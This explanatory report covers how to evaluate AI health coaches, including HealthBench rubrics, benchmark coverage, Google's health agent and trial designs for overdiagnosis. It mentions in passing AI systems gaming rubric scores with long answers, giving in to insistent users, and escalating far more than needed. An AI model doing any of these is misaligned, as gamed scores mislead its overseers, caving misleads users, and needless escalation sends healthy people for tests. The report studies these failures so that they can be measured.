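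| Send alerts only above an evidence threshold | Indirect support: the Michigan alerts worried many people and found few cases, but the study compared no thresholds |
| Keep product offers away from results | Indirect support: in Nickel and colleagues' study, people with nothing to sell were more balanced |
| Disclose financial interests | The same study gives a reason to disclose them but doesn't show that disclosure helps |

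A company that stops judging its coach by the time users spend with it needs other measures. It could ask a sample of users, a week after they get advice, whether they understood what to do and whether they did it. It could also track how often people ask again about a result that the coach has already explained. That number should fall if the explanations are clear, but it may also fall because some users have given up on the coach or taken the same worry to another chatbot. Asking a few of those who stopped would help the company find out why.

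The coach should end each conversation with the plan, for example "You don't need to do anything more about this until your repeat test on 3 March", so that the user knows it is safe to stop thinking about the result. If they come back the next day with the same question, the coach should ask whether anything has changed and then briefly repeat the earlier answer, because a fresh analysis would probably find something new to worry about. Users should always be able to report a symptom, regardless of any limit on conversation length.

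The company can apply the threshold rule from the discussion of next steps to alerts, interrupting the user only when acting on the alert would do more good than harm on average. Other findings can go in a weekly summary or appear only when the user looks for them. Stricter alerts will miss more disease, and Apple's hypertension notification already misses more than half of people with hypertension. The clinicians who set the weights for the threshold rule should therefore publish each alert's missed cases as well as its false alarms.

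To keep offers away from results, the coach recommends "a repeat ALT test" and doesn't mention the company's own panel. If the user asks where to get one, the coach can list several places with their prices, including the user's own doctor and any free option. Owens and Bettelheim report that Wachter proposes that clinicians' tools offer several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each, and the coach could present choices the same way. The list should include "do nothing" and "wait three months" whenever they are reasonable. This makes buying slower, which is a drawback for someone who needs care quickly. The coach should therefore make an exception for urgent cases, for example by giving a person with chest pain an emergency number instead of a comparison of clinics.

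Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to add and probably the weakest. A coach could say, "The company that makes me sells this scan and earns money if you book it." The user would then know to be careful, but not how much the company's interest had changed the advice or in which direction. A company might also feel freer to promote its products once it had disclosed that interest. Disclosure works best for conflicts of interest that a company can't remove, such as the subscription that pays for the coach.

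## Testing a coach before and after release

Few of these safeguards have supporting evidence, so a company that adopts them still has to test whether they improve its coach's advice. Existing evaluations cover medical knowledge well, but they seldom include a healthy person with one unusual test result, and they rarely follow users to see what care they later receive.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

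HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is probably the best-known test of health advice from language models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. Each conversation has a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain, with points for each. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades answers against these rubrics, which contain 48,000 criteria in total.

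*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

score = (points gained − penalties) ÷ total positive points available

A rubric for the man whose ALT rose from 30 to 38 might give 7 points for suggesting a repeat test and 5 for naming the symptoms that need urgent care. An answer that does both would score 12 out of 12, even if it also sent him for an ultrasound, unless a physician had written a penalty for the ultrasound. A 6-point penalty would lower that score to 50%. Across HealthBench, 76.1% of the criteria reward including something and 22.5% reward leaving something out, so a long answer probably has more points to gain than to lose.

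In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well the rubrics catch errors. They took OpenAI's o3's answers to a sample of HealthBench questions, had another model insert one error into each answer, and compared the scores before and after.

| Planted error | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not urgent enough | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Advice too urgent | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% |
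| An extra, unsupported diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% |
| Too much confidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% |

HealthBench therefore penalises some excessive care, but less reliably than it penalises delay. The experiment can't show how often HealthBench penalises a needless blood test or scan, because the researchers' 13 types of error include failing to recommend a necessary test but don't include recommending an unnecessary one. Most of the clinicians who reviewed a sample of the planted errors thought that overly urgent advice was unlikely to harm a patient. If the physicians who write rubrics agree, they will seldom write penalties for such advice.

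Rubrics can do better. *Health-SCORE* (2026) includes criteria for whether recommended examinations, laboratory tests and imaging are appropriate. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion that named over-triage, it caught 86.4% of the planted cases. Their added criteria also produced false alarms, most clearly by flagging real studies as invented.

Responding under uncertainty is one of HealthBench's seven themes, but *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" leaves the judge to decide what counts as overstating it. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. A coach could therefore earn points for sounding cautious about a blood result when the real doubt is whether treatment helps.

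In Farrow and colleagues' sample, o3 scored 61%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, focuses on clinically realistic tasks. LLM Reference, a website that tracks scores, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026, the highest of three models. Anthropic scores its models differently, so its figures are not comparable.

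HealthBench Professional may be even less sensitive to bad advice. It averages about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the original sample, and 89% of planted errors left its scores unchanged. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an AI judge to check the criteria. The judge flagged 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, though other judges might flag a different share.

### Questions that benchmarks leave out

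Even a perfect rubric can only grade the questions it comes with. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench. All four researchers work at Apple. These are the shares most relevant to a health coach:

| What the question involved | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Data from a wearable | 17.7% |
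| Laboratory results | 5.2% |
| A person over 65 | 4.6% |
| An imaging report | 3.8% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% |
| Text copied from a medical record | 0.6% |

Preventive care accounts for 23% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Wearable data came mainly from two sets of Fitbit questions about sleep and fitness, so they are less well covered than they appear. About 92% of all the questions were single messages, which could not test whether a model gives in when a user insists.

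GPT-5.2 sorted the questions, and two physicians who checked 80 of them found 97% of its labels reasonable. Rajkomar and colleagues did not test whether models do worse on the rarer kinds of question. They argue that a good average provides little evidence either way, so a company can't cite a high benchmark score to show that its coach explains scan reports well.

### Google's Personal Health Agent

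Google researchers have run one of the largest tests of a system close to a health coach. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, a research prototype with three AI agents that run on Gemini 2.0. A data science agent analyses wearable data, a domain expert agent interprets the data alongside medical records and published research, and a health coach agent helps the user set goals. An orchestrator decides which agent leads on each question and which ones assist.

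Google Research's *The anatomy of a personal health agent* describes a test of a prototype agent with simulated users. The researchers chose 50 profiles from about 1,200 people who had shared their Fitbit data, questionnaire answers and blood test results, and worked with primary care physicians to write a background story for each. A Gemini model then played each person in conversations with the prototype and two simpler systems. Twenty people who used wearables and five experts in fitness, sport or nutrition read the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. The experts ranked the prototype first 80% of the time, and the wearable users did so 49% of the time.

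Users evidently miss differences that experts notice, so a company should not rely on user ratings alone. Another reason comes from a smaller comparison, in which 17 people judged the domain expert agent trustworthy in 96.9% of ratings and the underlying model in 38.7%. Yet the two did about equally well on relevance, and the underlying model scored slightly higher on grounding its answers in the person's data. The agent's citations may have made people trust it more.

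A coach that doesn't check whether it has enough data to answer a question may find a trend in four nights of sleep. When the researchers graded plans for analysing a user's data, the underlying model scored only 5.3% on this check, while the data science agent scored 66.5%.

Five doctors also compared health summaries for 30 people and rated 65% of the domain expert agent's as useful or very useful, compared with 30% of the underlying model's. The 2025 preprint described the agent's safety ratings as highly favourable. *Nature* published a version of the study in October 2026. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that 17% of the summaries had safety gaps. That figure does not separate missed warnings from needless alarms, both of which would be safety gaps.

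The doctors also rated how comprehensive the summaries were. Comprehensiveness is desirable, but a summary that discusses every borderline result will look comprehensive even if it leads to three unnecessary tests for a healthy person. The conversations were simulated, so nobody could misread the advice, ignore it or act on it. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet studied long-term effects on behaviour.

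### What happens when people use the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested real users rather than simulated ones. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person received a written medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

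| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the right level of care no more often than the comparison group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

Much of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation with users. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models also suggested wrong conditions, and users were only slightly better than the models at picking out the right ones. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and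 the other to get emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these failures. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. Simulated users did better than real people, and their results were only weakly correlated with real people's results. This is a good reason to be cautious about the simulated conversations in the Google study.

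The three models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were also acting out a scenario, so they had less reason to describe every symptom or think hard about the answer. But people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. If real users do the same, a coach that learns to sound calmer could encourage them to wait when they are already inclined to.

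### Obstacles for outside testers

Independent researchers would find it hard to repeat such tests on today's products. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to find out whether health chatbots give different advice to different kinds of people. They describe five obstacles:

- Simple factual questions got stable answers, which hid any tendency to give in later in a conversation.
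- The products did not disclose which facts about a user affect the answer, and researchers could not always reset them to a blank state.
- Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing.
- Checks of accuracy missed tone and omissions, and an AI judge may share the faults of the model it judges.
- Companies changed their models without publishing version numbers, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

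Researchers can avoid some of these problems by sending questions through a company's programming interface, but they may not be testing what users see. For example, a test from an empty ChatGPT account would miss the effect of a user's connected health data.

The paper reports obstacles rather than error rates, so it doesn't show that the chatbots gave bad advice. Gorijavolu and colleagues make the modest request that companies disclose which user data affect health answers, publish version numbers, give researchers legal protection, and monitor advice after release. A company can already run every test below on its own coach, but it chooses which results to publish, so outside access matters most when the results are bad.

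### A test plan before release

The company should begin with matched pairs of cases that share the same result but differ in one fact, so that only one of them needs prompt action. Earlier examples provide several:

| Shared result | Can wait | Needs action |
|---|---|---|
| Watch alert for high blood pressure at 25 | Feels well: measure at home for a week | Severe headache and blurred vision: get medical help now |
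| ALT up from 30 to 38 | Feels well: repeat in three months | Yellow eyes: get medical help that day |
| Small adrenal lump that looks benign | Never had cancer: routine appointment about hormones | Had breast cancer: contact the cancer team this week |
| Sudden drop in estimated VO2 max | New watch, feels well: start a new baseline | Newly breathless on stairs: see a doctor soon |

A coach should get credit only if it handles both cases in a pair correctly. A coach that always recommends prompt care, or one that always reassures, would get half the cases right but none of the pairs. Clinicians who don't work for the company should write the correct answers and list the tests and appointments that each case doesn't need, so that the company can count how many of these the coach recommends.

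Testers should run each case many times, because a coach can give different answers to the same question. If it misses an emergency 10% of the time, a single run will probably look fine. The chance of seeing at least one miss in n runs is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for 10 runs and 95% for 29. If the coach misses only 1% of the time, a 95% chance of seeing a miss takes about 300 runs. The company should report the worst answers as well as the average.

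The next test presents each case in calm and anxious wording with identical facts. Differences in tone changed the advice in Gourabathina and colleagues' study, but some advice would change by chance even with the same wording. Suppose the recommended urgency differs between two runs of the calm version in 8% of comparisons, and between a calm run and an anxious one in 20%. The best estimate of the effect of wording is the additional 12 percentage points. Without repeating the calm version, the company would attribute all 20 points to wording.

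Testers should write two versions of each long conversation. In the first, a user asks for an unnecessary scan five times without adding any new facts, and the coach's advice should stay the same. In the second, the user mentions a new symptom on the fourth request, perhaps in the middle of a complaint, and the advice should change. Tests of sycophancy usually include only the first version, which a coach could pass by never changing its advice.

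Finally, the company should test the coach on people, including some with high health anxiety and some who find numbers difficult. Each person would imagine receiving a particular result, then either talk to the coach or use their normal sources. Researchers would then ask what the result means, what the person intends to do and by when, and what would make them seek care sooner. This test can show when people misread a correct message. It would also show whether the coach corrects people who are right, which MedRedFlag did not measure.

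### Weighing misses against needless escalations

Suppose a company tests coaches on 100 cases, of which 5 are urgent. Coach A recommends urgent care in all 5, but also in 60 cases that don't need it. Coach B recommends it in only 10 cases that don't need it, but misses one urgent case. Coach C, added for comparison, never recommends urgent care.

| | Coach A | Coach B | Coach C |
|---|---|---|---|
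| Urgent cases missed | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Needless escalations | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 89% | 95% |

Coach C has the highest accuracy but is useless in an emergency. Accuracy gives every error equal weight, so missing a heart attack lowers the score no more than recommending an unnecessary trip to the doctor. Because most cases are not urgent, a coach can score very well even if it misses all the urgent ones.

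To choose between the coaches, someone has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a needless escalation. If a needless escalation counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss counts as M units, Coach A's total is 60, Coach B's is 10 + M, and Coach C's is 5M. A is better than B only if a miss is more than 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, and C is better than B only if a miss is less than 2.5 times as bad. B is the best of the three when M is between 2.5 and 50.

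Many people would set M well above 50 for a missed stroke and choose A, but would choose B for a delayed diagnosis of mildly high cholesterol. The company should score emergencies separately from slower conditions, using weights that independent clinicians have published. It should also report misses and needless escalations separately, so people who disagree with those weights can apply their own.

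The break-even weight also depends on how common urgent cases are. If only 5 in 1,000 real users have an urgent problem, instead of 5 in 100, and the coaches' error rates stay the same, then for every 1,000 users A escalates about 628 needlessly and B about 105. B still misses one person. A is then better only if one miss is worse than about 524 needless escalations. A test set with a much higher share of emergencies than real use can therefore make an alarmist coach look much better than it would be in practice.

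Five urgent cases are also far too few to show that a coach is safe. A coach that misses 45% of urgent cases on average still has about a 5% chance of catching all five. The test should contain hundreds of urgent cases, and the company can then adjust the totals to match how rare such cases are among its users.

### Counting tests and visits after release

A company can first try its coach on real patients while doctors watch. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) describes Google's test of AMIE, its medical AI, in a primary care clinic. AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

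Having no stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and received funding from Google's parent company. Its patients were already at a clinic, so it couldn't show whether AMIE sends healthy people to a clinic.

A company could test a coach by randomly giving half of its new users access now and the other half access a year later. With users' consent, it would use medical records or insurance claims to count blood tests, scans, appointments, biopsies and emergency admissions in both groups. The comparison should include everyone offered the coach, even those who never open it, because keen users may differ from other people in health and anxiety. If the coach is already in use, the company could instead randomise one policy, such as whether to suggest a repeat test before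 an appointment.

Detecting a change in needless care is much easier than detecting a change in missed disease. Suppose 30% of people would normally have an unplanned appointment within three months, and the coach reduces this to 27%. A trial would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the coach also doubled the rate of dangerous delays from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for the same chance of detecting that. A company could therefore run a small trial, find fewer appointments, and announce a success without noticing the harm. Several companies have enough users for the larger trial.

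Fewer appointments are not always better, because some of the missing ones might have led to treatment that people needed. Clinicians who don't know which group a person was in should review a sample of the records and judge which visits and tests were worthwhile.

### Why short tests miss overdiagnosis

Every pre-release test in the plan needs a correct answer, and nobody can give one for an overdiagnosed person. If Ruth's thyroid lump appeared in a benchmark, the pathologist's report would confirm cancer, and a coach that had sent her for the scan would get full marks. Better rubrics can penalise a scan that guidelines advise against, but they can't identify the people whose cancers would have stayed harmless. A one-year trial has the same problem, because any extra diagnoses could be harmless cancers or dangerous ones that doctors caught early.

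A long randomised trial can distinguish between the two possibilities. For example, 10,000 people could use a coach that encourages scans, while another 10,000 do not. After three years, the encouragement would stop and both groups would receive the same ordinary care.

| Total cancers diagnosed | Coach group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 90 | 50 |
| After 15 years | 190 | 170 |

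After three years, the coach group has 40 more diagnoses than the comparison group. If the scans had only found cancers early, the comparison group would catch up as those cancers caused symptoms. By year 15 the gap has narrowed to 20, and those 20 cancers were probably overdiagnosed. That is 22% of the 90 found in the first three years. The trial would also have to compare deaths to show whether finding the other cancers early helped.

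This design works only if the comparison group doesn't start getting the same scans. If it does, some people in that group will be overdiagnosed too, and the gap between the groups will close even if the coach caused overdiagnosis. Researchers therefore couldn't use the trial to measure overdiagnosis if they gave the comparison group the coach after a year, although they could still use it to count appointments. Companies would also replace the coach many times in 15 years, so testing a lasting policy, such as recommending a particular scan, makes more sense than testing one version of the software.

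Comparing regions or countries where a coach launches at different times would be faster and cheaper. Researchers would look for the South Korean pattern after each launch. New scanners or a change in guidelines could produce the same pattern, so researchers would need to study several launches at different times. Comparing users with non-users in one country would give even weaker evidence, because people who buy wearables may have better access to doctors.

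Companies don't have to wait for these results before changing a coach's advice. If the first year of a trial shows that the coach is sending more healthy people for thyroid ultrasounds, the evidence from South Korea is already enough to justify the change.
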